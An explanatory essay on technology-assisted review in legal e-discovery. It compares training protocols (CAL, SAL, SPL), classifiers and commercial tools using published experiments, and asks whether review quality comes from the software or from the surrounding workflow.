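# Does the quality of AI-assisted oversight come from the tool or from the workflow around it? Evidence from legal document review

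## How machine-assisted document review works, and what the question asks

Technology-assisted review (TAR) is a form of document review in which software uses human judgments on some documents to rank or classify the rest. Lawyers have used it since about 2010 to find the documents their clients must hand over in a lawsuit or government investigation. Courts in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia have approved its use, as Grossman and Cormack (2020) report in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*. Researchers have also tested it, often by running several methods on the same collection and counting what each one found.

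People now use AI to check many kinds of material and conduct that they could not check unaided, a practice known as AI-assisted oversight. The document review tests measure how well such checking works, and they offer some evidence on whether its quality comes from the software or from how people train, use and check it.

### What discovery requires

Legal document review is part of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must find and hand over documents that the other side has validly requested. In US federal courts, *Rule 34* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a party request documents and electronic files in its opponent's possession, custody or control. Rule 26, in *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, limits requests to material that is relevant to a claim or defence and not privileged. Privilege mainly protects communications between lawyer and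 client. The request must also be proportional to the case, given the money at stake, the parties' resources and the burden of searching. Lawyers call a document that meets a request's criteria "responsive" or "relevant", and the two words are interchangeable for most purposes.

The party that holds the documents searches them. *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard and Webber, 2013), a survey of the field, describes the resulting imbalance, in which the requesting party writes its request without seeing the collection and the producing party carries it out on its opponent's behalf. The law requires a reasonable search, not a perfect one. An attorney must sign the response, certifying that it follows a reasonable inquiry, and a court must sanction a signer who breaks this rule without substantial justification. Handing over too much can also bring sanctions, because a mass of irrelevant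 files obscures the relevant ones.

Similar duties arise in antitrust investigations and freedom-of-information requests, but not in every legal system. A party to a German lawsuit, for instance, can demand only documents it can identify one by one.

### Why nobody reads everything

*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) describes one large review, done to answer a US Justice Department request about Verizon's acquisition of the telecommunications company MCI. The collection came from 83 employees and held 2.3 million documents, or 1.6 million without duplicates. A team of 225 attorneys reviewed these for about four months, working seven days a week and sixteen hours a day. The review cost $13.6 million, about $8.50 per document, and the department received 176,440 items, about 11% of the documents reviewed.

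Manual review is expensive because reading documents takes a long time. At the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs to compare search methods on shared collections, volunteer assessors averaged 20 to 25 documents an hour from 2006 to 2008. Oard and Webber also cite an industry figure of 50 to 60. Even at 50 an hour, reviewing a million emails would take 20,000 hours, about a year's work for ten lawyers.

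Keyword search was the earlier remedy, and a 1985 study by Blair and Maron showed its weakness. They had legal teams search some 40,000 documents about a San Francisco Bay Area train that failed to stop at the end of the line. The searchers believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they had found about 20%. As Roitblat and colleagues recount, the software matched the words it was given, but the searchers failed to guess the words people had used. Staff on the railway's side wrote of "the unfortunate incident", while the victim's side wrote of an "accident" or a "disaster". A classifier that learns from examples reduces this problem because nobody has to list the vocabulary in advance.

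### From collection to production

The usual diagram of the process is EDRM's *Electronic Discovery Reference Model* (2023), an industry model whose stages run from an organisation's everyday information management, before any dispute, to the presentation of evidence. EDRM offers it as a basis for discussion, not as the only right way to work. The model dates from 2005, and Westlaw Today (2025) still recommended it after AI review tools had arrived.

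A review starts with the producing party's lawyers and technical staff choosing which people, computer systems and date ranges to cover. They then copy the files in a way that prevents alteration. Later steps won't examine anything they leave out. For example, they may leave out an employee who seemed unconnected with the dispute but received a copy of the crucial email.

Culling then shrinks the collection. Software detects duplicates, which can be numerous. The TREC organisers classed 63% of the messages in their collection from the energy company Enron as copies of others. Lawyers may also filter by file type or search term. Grossman and Cormack advise against using search terms to discard documents before TAR, because each filter loses some relevant documents and TAR removes the main reason for filtering, which was to save reviewers' time.

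The software ranks documents using a classifier, an algorithm that scores each document by how likely it is to be relevant. The classifier first breaks each document into features, such as words, phrases or fragments of words. People label some documents as relevant or not, and the algorithm learns from these examples which features go with each label. Logistic regression, a common choice, estimates how well each feature separates relevant from irrelevant documents and combines these estimates into a probability that the document is relevant. Newer products built on generative models can use a written description of relevance instead of labelled examples.

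A training protocol determines which documents people label, when training stops, and how the scores are used. In simple passive learning (SPL), a person picks the training documents or draws them at random. In simple active learning (SAL), the software selects the documents whose relevance is most uncertain, people label them, and review begins only after training has stopped. In continuous active learning (CAL), training and review happen together. Reviewers always read the highest-scoring unread documents, and the software retrains the classifier after each batch. Grossman and Cormack, who developed CAL and hold the trademark, consider it the most effective protocol when people will read every document before production.

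People play two roles in this process. The operator sets up and steers the tool, including supplying the first examples and deciding when to stop. The reviewer judges individual documents. One person may do both. Reviewers usually read what the software has selected, and lawyers often make a separate pass for privilege, which takes legal expertise and costs more. Before production, a careful team draws random samples from the documents it plans to hand over and from those it has set aside, to estimate how much relevant material it found and how much it missed. The requesting party then receives the documents, normally with a log of those withheld as privileged.

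### The basic measures

Suppose a collection holds 100,000 documents, of which 1,000 are relevant. Its prevalence, the share of the whole collection that is relevant, is 1%. A review selects 1,200 documents, and 800 of them are relevant.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Not selected | 200 | 98,600 | 98,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

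Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the process finds, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Precision is the share of selected documents that are relevant, here 800 out of 1,200, or 67%. Accuracy, the share of all documents classified correctly, would be 99.4% here, but that would mean very little, because a review that selected nothing would score 99%.

Recall and precision trade off against each other. If the operator lowers the cut-off score so that the software selects 3,000 documents, of which 900 are relevant, recall rises to 90% but precision falls to 30%. Reviewers read 1,800 more documents to find 100 more relevant ones. Lawyers tend to accept this trade-off up to a point, because courts usually punish parties more severely for missing documents than for surplus ones.

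The example treats the 1,000 relevant documents as known, but in a real case nobody knows exactly which documents are relevant. Evaluators instead score a review against a gold standard, a set of judgments that they treat as correct, often an expert's labels on a random sample. Competent reviewers disagree about many documents, so a recall of 80% means that the review found 80% of the documents that whoever made the gold standard would consider relevant. Recall also depends on the step at which it is measured, because the reviewers who read the 1,200 selected documents will reject some relevant ones by mistake.

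### Document review as oversight

Most of this structure also appears outside law. A few people with limited time have far more material than they can read. The items that matter are rare, and someone may not want them found. An auditor looking for fraud in a company's payments is in much the same position.

The Verizon matter was itself a case of oversight. A government department had to judge a merger, and much of the evidence was in the files of a company that wanted the merger to go ahead. The department received 176,440 items but not the other 1.4 million, and it depended on a search run by the company's own side. The attorneys had a duty to search honestly, but their client had an interest in the outcome. The department's position was harder than that of an overseer who runs the search, because it saw only the results and whatever the company's side chose or was required to disclose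 about the method.

### Where the tool ends

Deciding whether the tool or the workflow deserves credit requires a clear boundary between them, and vendors and practitioners have never agreed on one. Grossman and Cormack (2013) compiled *The Grossman–Cormack Glossary of Technology-Assisted Review* because practitioners were using one term for different processes and different terms for the same process. The confusion continued after the glossary was published, and *Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2018) quotes a supplier whose definition of TAR included removing duplicates, reporting, searching and even "workflow".

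Products differ as much as definitions do. The company H5 did well at TREC with a method based on hand-written rules, but building the rules takes subject experts, linguists and statisticians, and only a highly trained team can apply them, so a client who buys this "tool" is mostly buying people's work. Generative AI products bundle in other functions. Legal IT Insider's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the licence fee for yes-or-no classification also covers summaries, charts and narratives, which a test of classification doesn't examine.

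The question requires an explicit line between tool and workflow, even if that line is partly conventional. The tool is the software as supplied, including any built-in selection rule. The workflow is everything around the tool: protocol choices, people, instructions, the stopping rule, checks and disclosure.

With the line drawn here, a rule that shows reviewers the highest-scoring unread documents is part of the tool if the program allows no other rule, but the operator's choice of it is part of the workflow if the program offers several. Two reviews could therefore be identical, yet the credit would go to the tool in one and the workflow in the other. This makes a claim that "the tool made the difference" hard to interpret unless it specifies the component, such as the classifier or the selection rule.

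### Three readings of the question

Even with the line drawn, "does quality come from the tool or from the workflow?" can mean several things.

A researcher will usually take the question to be which component explains the gap between, say, a review that reached 80% recall and one that reached 50%. The answer depends on what varied among the reviews being compared. If every team used much the same classifier, the classifier cannot explain why some teams did better, even if none of them could have done the work without it. If the same teams had used a mixture of good and bad software, the software might explain most of the difference in their results.

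The manager of a review wants to know which component can be improved with the least money and effort, and that may not be the one that most affects quality. New software brings a licence fee and some disruption, and a lower cut-off means more hours of reading. Rewriting an ambiguous instruction to reviewers may take only an afternoon, so it can be a sensible place to start even if the gain is small.

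Judges, regulators and opposing parties don't take part in the review, so they need to know what to inspect before trusting the result. A component that nearly always works may still need inspection if its failures leave no trace in the documents handed over. Grossman and Cormack compare the problem to surgery. Patients want a surgeon and a procedure with a good record in similar cases, and they also want tests after their own operation. Similarly, they argue, a tool and its protocol should be shown to be effective beforehand, and the particular review should be validated afterwards, because neither step can replace the other. On this view, inspection covers both the tool and the workflow, whichever explains more of the variation in quality.

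### Holding one thing fixed

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that vary one component and hold the others fixed. If an experiment runs the same classifier under two training protocols, on the same collection and against the same gold standard, any difference in results beyond chance comes from the protocol. Comparing two classifiers under one protocol isolates the effect of the classifier in the same way.

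Many published comparisons change several things at once. The Verizon study compared two commercial systems with human review, but each provider used its own software and processes, and one provider also used 5,000 documents that the study's human re-reviewers had labelled. The results therefore cannot show which part of either provider's approach accounted for its performance.

The same difficulty arises in a later TREC exercise, where a fully automatic method scored 0.71, measured at the point where recall and precision are equal, and two efforts with human help scored 0.67 and 0.51. In *Automatic and Semi-Automatic Document Selection for Technology-Assisted Review*, Grossman, Cormack and Roegiest asked how far chance and inconsistent adherence to the exercise's rules, rather than the human help itself, could have produced the gaps. The two human-assisted scores were also further from each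 other than the better one was from the automatic score, so human help can hardly be treated as one component with one effect.

The test is most directly useful for explanation. A manager also needs prices, and an outsider needs to know how badly each component can fail, which an average does not show. Because components interact, a difference measured with one component held fixed may shrink or disappear when that component changes. For example, a better classifier helps little if the operator stops after the first few hundred documents, and even the most careful reviewer cannot recover an email that a date filter removed.

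## How the training protocol changes what one classifier finds

Two law firms could run the same software on the same files and find different documents if one trained it on a random sample and the other on the documents the software ranked highest.

### The three protocols step by step

In simple passive learning (SPL), the operator trains the classifier on documents chosen at random, by hand or by keyword search, and then checks whether the top-scoring documents would make an adequate set to review. If not, reviewers label more documents, again chosen by the operator or at random, and the software retrains the classifier. Once the operator is satisfied, training ends and reviewers read the documents above a cut-off score.

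Simple active learning (SAL) begins with a seed set, a first batch of labelled documents usually drawn from a keyword search or a random sample. The software then picks the documents to label next by choosing those whose scores are closest to the dividing line between relevant and irrelevant, a rule known as uncertainty sampling. Training stops when more labels no longer seem worth their cost, a point practitioners call "stabilisation". The software then scores the collection one last time, and reviewers read the documents in ranked order.

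Continuous active learning (CAL) also begins with a seed set, but then always picks the highest-scoring unread documents, a rule called relevance feedback. The review ends when new batches contain so few relevant documents that continuing would cost more than the case justifies. The software discards each classifier after using it to choose the next batch.

The CAL cycle is also used outside law. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser tool for choosing which studies to include in a systematic review. The tool starts from a few labelled records, shows the records most likely to be relevant first, and retrains after every decision.

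### One classifier, eight matters

In *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2014) ran all three protocols with the same features and algorithm. Their program split the first 30,000 bytes of each document into overlapping four-byte fragments (about four letters each) and recorded which fragments occurred. A support vector machine then computed the boundary that best separated the relevant examples from the irrelevant ones, and scored every other document by which side of the boundary it fell on and how far away it was. Cormack and Grossman did not tune the program to any particular legal matter.

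Four of the eight matters came from the 2009 TREC exercise. They used a collection of 723,537 documents, with requests on subjects such as financial forecasts and fantasy football. The other four came from real legal proceedings and had between about 294,000 and 1.1 million documents each. The share of relevant documents ranged from 0.25% to 3.92%, which Cormack and Grossman considered typical of the cases they had worked on.

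The experiment simulated its human reviewer. Whenever a protocol called for a label, the program looked up the decision that a reviewer had made in an earlier review of the same collection. Measured against the gold standard, those decisions had recall of 84% to 100% and precision of 31% to 100%. The gold standard was a separate set of judgments, so the reviewer's mistakes could impair the classifier's training without distorting the scoring in the same way.

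The main measure was "75% recall effort", the number of documents people must read before the process has found 75% of the relevant ones. It counts all documents read in training and later review, whether relevant or not. For SAL and SPL, the effort depends on when training stops, so Cormack and Grossman calculated it for many training-set sizes. They reported the effort at some fixed sizes and at the best size, which they could identify only in hindsight. The table gives the effort in thousands of documents.

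| Matter | Prevalence | CAL | SAL, best size | SAL, 2,000 | SAL, 8,000 | SPL, best size | SPL, 2,000 | SPL, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 237 | 10 | 56 | 284 | 164 |
| 202 | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 34 | 14 | 26 | 47 | 26 |
| 203 | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 43 | 10 | 99 | 521 | 154 |
| 207 | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 55 | 13 | 35 | 103 | 36 |
| A | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 210 | 12 | 85 | 502 | 204 |
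| B | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 119 | 11 | 20 | 142 | 21 |
| C | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| D | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 60 | 53 | 37 | 55 | 37 |

In Matter 201, reviewers had to read 6,000 documents with continuous active learning (CAL), 7,000 with simple active learning (SAL) and 56,000 with simple passive learning (SPL), even with the best possible training-set size. With a training set of 2,000, SPL required 284,000. At 50 documents an hour, that review would take 5,680 hours, compared with 120 for CAL. CAL took less effort than SPL in all eight matters, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the two were equally good.

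When training stopped at the right moment, SAL required at most 25% more reading than CAL, but stopping at the wrong moment could add far more. Training on 2,000 documents was ideal in Matter C, but in Matter A it would have meant reading 210,000 documents instead of 12,000. This happens because uncertainty sampling uses up the documents with middling scores during training, leaving mostly high-scoring and low-scoring ones for review. Reviewers find relevant documents quickly until the high scorers run out, and then find very few. SAL therefore matches CAL only around one level of recall, which an operator can't easily predict.

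The gap was small in Matter C, where the three protocols needed 4,000, 5,000 and 7,000 documents. Only 0.48% of its documents were relevant, a smaller share than in Matters 202, 207 and B, where SPL needed more than twice as much reading as CAL, so rarity alone cannot explain the gap. Perhaps the relevant documents in Matter C were similar enough for a few examples to be enough, but Cormack and Grossman did not test this.

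### Why random samples miss rare types

The best-known argument for choosing training documents at random is that they represent the collection, whereas a person's choices could bias the classifier towards what that person already expects to find. Herbert Roitblat, who worked on the Verizon study, was among those who defended random, or "passive", sampling against active learning.

Nearly all of the collection is irrelevant, so a representative random sample contains few relevant documents. In Matter 203, 1,000 random documents would contain two or three relevant ones on average, and in Matter D about 39. The classifier must learn what makes a document relevant from these few examples.

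The problem is worse for rare types of relevant document. Cormack and Grossman imagine a collection of 1,000,000 emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, in which 10,000 emails and 1,000 spreadsheets are relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents would contain, on average, ten relevant emails and one relevant spreadsheet. There is about a 37% chance that the sample would contain no relevant spreadsheets. In that case, every spreadsheet the classifier trains on would be irrelevant, and it may learn to give all spreadsheets a low score. A sample three times as large would reduce the chance to about 5%, but the classifier might still have only a few relevant spreadsheets to learn from.

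CAL can still find rare types of relevant documents. Once reviewers have read the most obvious relevant emails, the next-highest-scoring documents are those that share some of the emails' vocabulary, and these may include a spreadsheet. After a reviewer marks it relevant, similar spreadsheets rise in the ranking. A keyword search for the seed set can also find a rare type at the start.

Cormack and Grossman found it hard to imagine how a blind spot could survive this process, but they support this with an argument rather than a measurement. If the relevant spreadsheets shared almost no words with the relevant emails, reviewers might stop before reaching the spreadsheets. Overall recall would do little to reveal the problem, because a review that found every relevant email and no spreadsheets would still score 91%.

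### Where the review starts

The main comparison varied both the seed set and the way later training documents were chosen. CAL and SAL started from 1,000 documents drawn from keyword search results, while SPL started from 1,000 random ones. In a 2014 post archived by ComplexDiscovery, the information-retrieval researcher William Webber pointed out that the two choices are separate questions, which the study had partly conflated.

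Additional runs in the same study help separate the effect of the seed set from that of the rule for choosing later documents. When SPL started from the same keyword seeds as CAL and then continued with random documents, it required less review in every matter. The number of documents reviewed fell from 56,000 to 36,000 in Matter 201 and from 99,000 to 26,000 in Matter 203, but CAL still needed only 6,000 in each. When both protocols started from random seeds, CAL required less review in seven of the eight matters. The selection rule therefore has a large effect of its own, usually larger than that of the seed set.

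Matter 203 was the exception. With a random seed set, the effort to reach 75% recall rose from 6,000 documents to 637,000 for CAL, and from 6,000 to 614,000 for SAL. Only two of the 1,000 seed documents were relevant, too few for the classifier to find more. Both methods did worse than reading the collection in random order, which would take about 543,000 documents. SPL did better from a random start, needing 99,000 documents with the best training-set size, presumably because it kept drawing random documents, a few of which were relevant.

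The crude keyword search that prevented this failure looked for "forecast", "earnings", "profit", "quarter" or "balance sheet". Only 3.4% of the documents it found were relevant, but 1,000 of them would include about 34 relevant examples instead of two.

Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, redesigned the process to avoid such failures. Their version starts from one document known to be relevant, or from the text of the request treated as a document. Each round, the software adds 100 new random documents and temporarily labels them irrelevant, so that the classifier has something to contrast with the relevant ones. The first batch for review contains one document, and each later batch is about 10% larger, so the classifier can learn from its early mistakes before reviewers have read much.

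With this design, Matter 203 took between 3,800 and 4,300 documents, depending on the kind of seed, and the differences between seeds were no larger than chance variation. The earlier experiment therefore failed because its seed set contained almost nothing relevant, not because the set was random. The new design also used different features and a different version of the support vector machine, partly because Cormack and Grossman could not get the old software to work well with so few examples. Because the change of protocol depended on a change of tool, the improvement cannot be attributed to either alone.

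The redesigned method still failed on a few topics in other collections, finding almost nothing beyond the seed. Cormack and Grossman argue that a user would notice this quickly and start again with a different seed. That is plausible, but it relies on a person to catch the failure.

In *Evaluation of Seed Set Selection Approaches and Active Learning Strategies*, Mahoney, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested five ways of choosing a 500-document seed set with six rules for choosing later documents. The choice of seeds generally made little difference after many rounds. It had the most effect when the software selected the top-ranked documents, as CAL does. In the legal matter with the lowest share of relevant documents, 3.6%, seeds from keywords or from clusters of similar documents gave better results than random ones in the early rounds. These findings partly conflict with the view of US judge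 Andrew Peck, who wrote in 2015 that the contents of the seed set are "much less significant" under CAL, a point relevant to disputes over whether parties must disclose their seeds. Under CAL, having enough relevant examples in the seed set probably matters more than its exact contents, especially when relevant documents are rare.

### How far to trust the 2014 result

The simulated reviewer always gives the same answer about the same document, whereas a person's answer may depend on what they have just read, how tired they are and how many relevant documents they have come to expect. Cormack and Grossman conjecture that these effects would favour CAL, because its reviewers see similar documents together and see good examples early. In *Empirical Evaluations of Active Learning Strategies in Legal Document Review*, Chhatwal, Huber-Fliflet and colleagues (2019) warn that disagreement within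 a large team about what is relevant could instead work against CAL, because the software may keep selecting the wrong kind of document. The experiment can't settle this, because it had only one consistent reviewer per matter.

The source of the labels is a less obvious weakness. For the four TREC matters, the simulated reviewer's decisions came from an earlier TREC entry by Cormack and a colleague, Mona Mojdeh, who had used an early form of CAL. Any relevant document they had missed was labeled irrelevant when a protocol selected it for training. The problem is limited, because their decisions covered 84% to 90% of the relevant documents according to an independent TREC gold standard. In the four real matters, the gold standard consisted of the documents the parties eventually produced, so nobody can tell how well the protocols would have found relevant documents the original review missed.

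Hindsight mostly strengthens the conclusion. SAL and SPL were given the best possible training-set size without the sampling a real operator would need to estimate it, and SPL still did far worse than CAL. But CAL also benefited, because effort is counted only until recall reaches exactly 75%, and a real operator wouldn't know when that had happened. Cormack and Grossman left the question of when to stop to later research.

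Cormack and Grossman also have a commercial interest in the answer, because they hold trademarks on the name and a patent on a version of CAL for large collections. Their own repetitions agree with the original. In 2015 they tested the protocols again with word-based features on the same eight matters and on 103 subjects from a Reuters news collection, and CAL almost always matched or beat SAL and SPL. *Comparing four Technology-Assisted Review (TAR) protocols on the RCV1-v2 dataset* includes separate graphs for every subject. Cormack and Grossman also released the software for the 2014 simulation, so others can check the method, although the documents from the real legal matters are not public.

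### When relevant documents are common

Every matter in the 2014 study had a prevalence of 4% or less. Cormack and Grossman expected CAL's advantage over SPL to shrink at higher prevalence but not to disappear. Chhatwal and colleagues, a team of lawyers and consultants, provided evidence from five real matters with prevalences up to 40%.

The study used one algorithm, logistic regression, with three rules for choosing training documents: top-ranked, most uncertain and random. For each rule, the table shows the total reading needed for 75% recall, as a share of the collection, at the round of training where that total was lowest. The total includes both the training documents and everything above the final cut-off. The "Minimum" column shows the share that reviewers would have to read if the software made no mistakes.

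| Prevalence | Minimum | Top-ranked | Uncertain | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40.2% | 30.2% | 36.5% | 37.1% | 38.1% |
| 31.4% | 23.6% | 34.1% | 33.8% | 36.8% |
| 13.0% | 9.7% | 14.2% | 14.2% | 16.9% |
| 4.2% | 3.1% | 13.5% | 13.4% | 19.2% |
| 3.6% | 2.7% | 19.8% | 19.4% | 29.3% |

Reviewers had to read 48% more with random selection than with top-ranked selection at the lowest prevalence, but only 4% more at the highest. When 40% of the documents are relevant, a random sample contains plenty of examples, and reviewers must do most of the reading whichever method they use. Top-ranked and uncertain selection performed almost equally at every prevalence, as CAL and SAL had in 2014 when SAL stopped at the best moment.

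Chhatwal and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the popular top-ranked rule is usually not the most efficient, mainly because of the number of training rounds rather than the amount of reading. In the matter with 40% prevalence, top-ranked selection reached its best result after 181 rounds and uncertain selection after 11, although the two totals differed by less than one percentage point. The extra rounds take computing time and management effort. They matter much more if the lawyers want to stop early and let the classifier decide about the remaining documents.

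Mahoney and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Chhatwal's, looked at this case more closely in a matter with 14% prevalence. They compared top-ranked selection with a new rule that chooses documents near the cut-off score for 75% recall. After 40 rounds, reviewers had labelled 10,500 documents. Stopping then would have meant reviewing or handing over 33% of the collection with top-ranked selection and 14% with the new rule. When training continued until each rule reached its best result, the shares were 13.6% and 13.3%, respectively.

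Top-ranked selection is good at finding relevant documents but can be slow to produce a classifier that works well on the rest. It keeps supplying examples similar to those the classifier already handles, while documents near the cut-off expose its remaining mistakes. The apparent conflict with the 2014 study comes largely from how the classifier is used after training. Finding relevant documents quickly matters most when people will read every document before production, but lawyers who intend to rely on the classifier's decisions need a good classifier early.

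### When a separate training stage costs less

CAL is a one-phase workflow, while SAL and SPL are two-phase workflows that separate training from review. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) argue in *On Minimizing Cost in Legal Document Review Workflows* that the choice between them depends on prices that earlier research had mostly ignored. A law firm may want senior lawyers to label the training documents, because each label influences the classification of many other documents. Senior associates can bill up to $1,000 an hour, compared with perhaps $40 for a contract lawyer who does the rest of the review.

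In the simplest version of their model, the total cost is

*αbt* + *βr*

where *b* is the number of documents in a batch, *t* is the number of training batches, and *r* is the number of further documents people must read from the top of the final ranking to reach the recall target. A label costs *α* during training and *β* during review. In a one-phase workflow, training continues until *r* is zero.

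If *α* and *β* are equal, the next 200 documents cost the same to read in either stage. Reading them as training documents also improves the classifier, so a single phase of continuous training is cheaper. If a training label costs ten times as much as a review label, a batch of 200 pays for itself only if it removes at least 2,000 documents from the later review. Early batches may do that, but each batch tends to improve the classifier less than the one before, so at some point switching to review becomes cheaper.

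The full model also has separate prices for relevant and irrelevant documents. If every relevant document needs an extra privilege check at a fixed price, the best time to stop training doesn't change, because reviewers must find the same number of relevant documents either way. If relevant documents instead take longer to read, finding them in the expensive stage wastes money, and uncertainty sampling has an advantage in the model.

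Yang and colleagues tested the model with logistic regression and a recall target of 80% on 804,414 news articles, a 20% sample of those articles, and 274,124 emails to and from Jeb Bush as governor of Florida. When all labels cost the same, a two-phase workflow with uncertainty sampling cost between 10% and 21% more on average than a one-phase workflow with relevance feedback. When training labels cost ten times as much, the two-phase workflow cost between 22% and 40% less. When they cost twice as much, it saved about 10% on the full news collection but nothing on the two smaller collections.

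SAL and CAL each combine a method of selecting training documents with a decision about when to stop training, and the experiments tested these choices separately. A team can select top-ranked documents, as CAL does, but stop training early and pass the rest to cheaper reviewers. When training labels cost ten times as much as the cheaper reviewers' labels, this combination cost between 36% and 47% less than continuing with top-ranked selection to the end. In two-phase workflows, top-ranked selection also usually cost less than uncertainty sampling. The prediction about slow-to-read relevant documents held only on the full news collection, where the cost of training a better classifier could be spread over more documents.

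These savings are upper limits, because the model assumes that the team switches at the best moment, that it then reads only as far as necessary, and that reviewers make no mistakes. Yang and colleagues found that the range of nearly ideal stopping points narrows as training becomes more expensive, and that it falls in different places for easy and hard subjects. Lewis worked for Reveal Data, which sells review software, so this side of the debate also has commercial interests.

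The best protocol depends largely on whether senior lawyers need to train the classifier. Cormack and Grossman's 2014 results suggest that they often don't, since CAL did well with one ordinary, fallible reviewer. A firm that uses the same contract lawyers throughout pays roughly the same rate for training and review, so it has little reason to use two phases. Two phases make sense again if nobody will check the classifier's decisions on relevance. The US Justice Department's model agreement for antitrust investigations is written for such a process, in which people do little in the second phase except screen for privilege. The best protocol can therefore change with a staffing decision or an agreement between the parties, even if the software and the documents stay the same.

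### Other classifiers and newer tests

The 2014 ranking of protocols did not depend on the support vector machine. Cormack and Grossman repeated most of the experiments with logistic regression and got similar results. Naive Bayes, a simpler method that treats each feature as independent evidence, did worse overall, but the protocols kept the same order. Cormack and Grossman gave no figures for these runs. All three algorithms work similarly, by adding up evidence from individual features.

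*Goldilocks* (Yang, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2021) compared logistic regression with BERT, a neural language model that had learned general patterns of English from books and Wikipedia before the review began. It tested each classifier with relevance feedback and with uncertainty sampling, and scored the final rankings by R-precision, the share of relevant documents among the top *R*, where *R* is the total number of relevant documents.

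On news articles, logistic regression scored 0.79 with relevance feedback and 0.76 with uncertainty sampling. BERT at its best setting scored higher with uncertainty sampling (0.78) than with relevance feedback (0.76). Mao, Koopman and Zuccon (2024) repeated the experiment in *A Reproducibility Study of Goldilocks* and found the same pattern. Logistic regression scored 0.75 with relevance feedback and 0.73 with uncertainty sampling, while BERT scored 0.79 and 0.84. The better selection rule therefore depended on the classifier, at least by this measure.

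The results for reading costs were less stable. In the original study, BERT cost 11% less than logistic regression when both used uncertainty sampling, but 17% more when both used relevance feedback. Mao and colleagues found that BERT, at its best overall setting, was cheaper under both rules, by 3% with uncertainty sampling and 18% with relevance feedback. On the Jeb Bush emails, which resemble a legal collection more closely, BERT cost more than twice as much as logistic regression under either rule in both studies. These results show that a protocol's advantage with one kind of classifier may not carry over to another, though neither study gives a reason to abandon CAL. *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (2025) makes a similar point in its subtitle, which links a selection rule's success to the quality of the numerical representations a language model produces from the text.

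The newest legal evidence also comes from CAL's inventors. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed a review of 45,004 documents from the opioid litigation. Contract lawyers had labelled every document, so Cormack and Grossman could simulate reading them in a different order. CAL reached 64% recall, the same as the commercial machine-learning product in the original review, with less reading. Neither could go higher because the contract lawyers had rejected about a third of the documents that the expert who set the standard considered relevant. The result supports the 2014 finding, but it comes from a single case, and the software changed along with the protocol, so the protocol's effect can't be isolated.

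Cormack and Grossman also tested Scalable CAL (S-CAL), which they built from the same open-source program as their CAL. In S-CAL, reviewers label a sample of 2,000 documents and the software classifies the rest. Cormack and Grossman recommend CAL when reviewers have the final say on each document and S-CAL when the software does, because reading everything CAL selects is too expensive when nobody needs to read it. Their 2014 study left out reviews in which documents go to the other side unread.

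## When the software itself makes the difference

A comparison in a large Irish lawsuit showed that two products can give very different results even when both are described as using the same training protocol, continuous active learning (CAL).

### Two tools in one lawsuit

The administrators of a collapsed insurance company sued its former auditors for about $1 billion, and the auditors demanded documents covering more than 15 years. The administrators collected over 300 million documents and wanted to search them with Cormack and Grossman's CAL software. First they had to convince the court that it would work at least as well as the leading commercial tool, which the auditors were using.

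*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) tested both tools on 169,000 documents from three key people in the company's administration. The researchers merged the auditors' 55 requests into ten topics, such as claims handling and underwriting policy. Ten experienced barristers, paid commercial rates, worked in five pairs. Each pair took one odd-numbered and one even-numbered topic and reviewed each with both tools. The pairs used CAL first on the odd-numbered topics and the commercial tool first on the even-numbered ones, so that memories of the first review would not always help the same tool.

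Lawyers who knew the case chose at least five relevant and five irrelevant documents to start each review. The review ended when fewer than 5% of the documents were relevant in three consecutive batches of 200. An independent reviewer then judged a sample without seeing the earlier decisions. The planned sample was 5,600 documents per topic, made up of documents that both tools, only one tool, or neither tool had shown to the barristers.

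In the table, precision is the share of all the documents the barristers read that they marked relevant. Cost is the price of their time per relevant document found.

| Topic | Used first | CAL recall | Commercial recall | CAL precision | Commercial precision | CAL cost | Commercial cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CAL | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.38 | €3.37 | €5.67 |
| 2 | Commercial | – | – | 0.89 | 0.30 | €2.75 | €4.95 |
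| 3 | CAL | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.41 | €2.93 | €4.81 |
| 4 | Commercial | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.17 | €8.15 | €11.34 |
| 5 | CAL | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.12 | €5.49 | €20.15 |
| 6 | Commercial | – | – | 0.94 | 0.31 | €2.97 | €6.31 |
| 7 | CAL | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.19 | €3.91 | €10.84 |
| 8 | Commercial | – | – | 0.55 | 0.11 | €2.78 | €9.29 |
| 9 | CAL | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.23 | €3.81 | €8.08 |
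| 10 | Commercial | – | – | 0.98 | 0.34 | €2.25 | €5.81 |

On topic 5, which covered the auditors' work for the company, the barristers found 78% of the relevant documents with CAL and 24% with the commercial tool. On topic 9, about loans and guarantees, they found 93% with CAL and 55% with the commercial tool.

Recall was almost the same on topic 4, underwriting and pricing policy, at 56% and 54%. CAL still seems to have saved reading. The paper's table lists 4,900 documents for CAL and 8,890 for the commercial tool, although the text describes CAL as needing more. O'Halloran and colleagues suspect that the material was ambiguous or the topic badly defined. If the topic was badly defined, the unclear instruction held back both tools, and better software couldn't make up for it.

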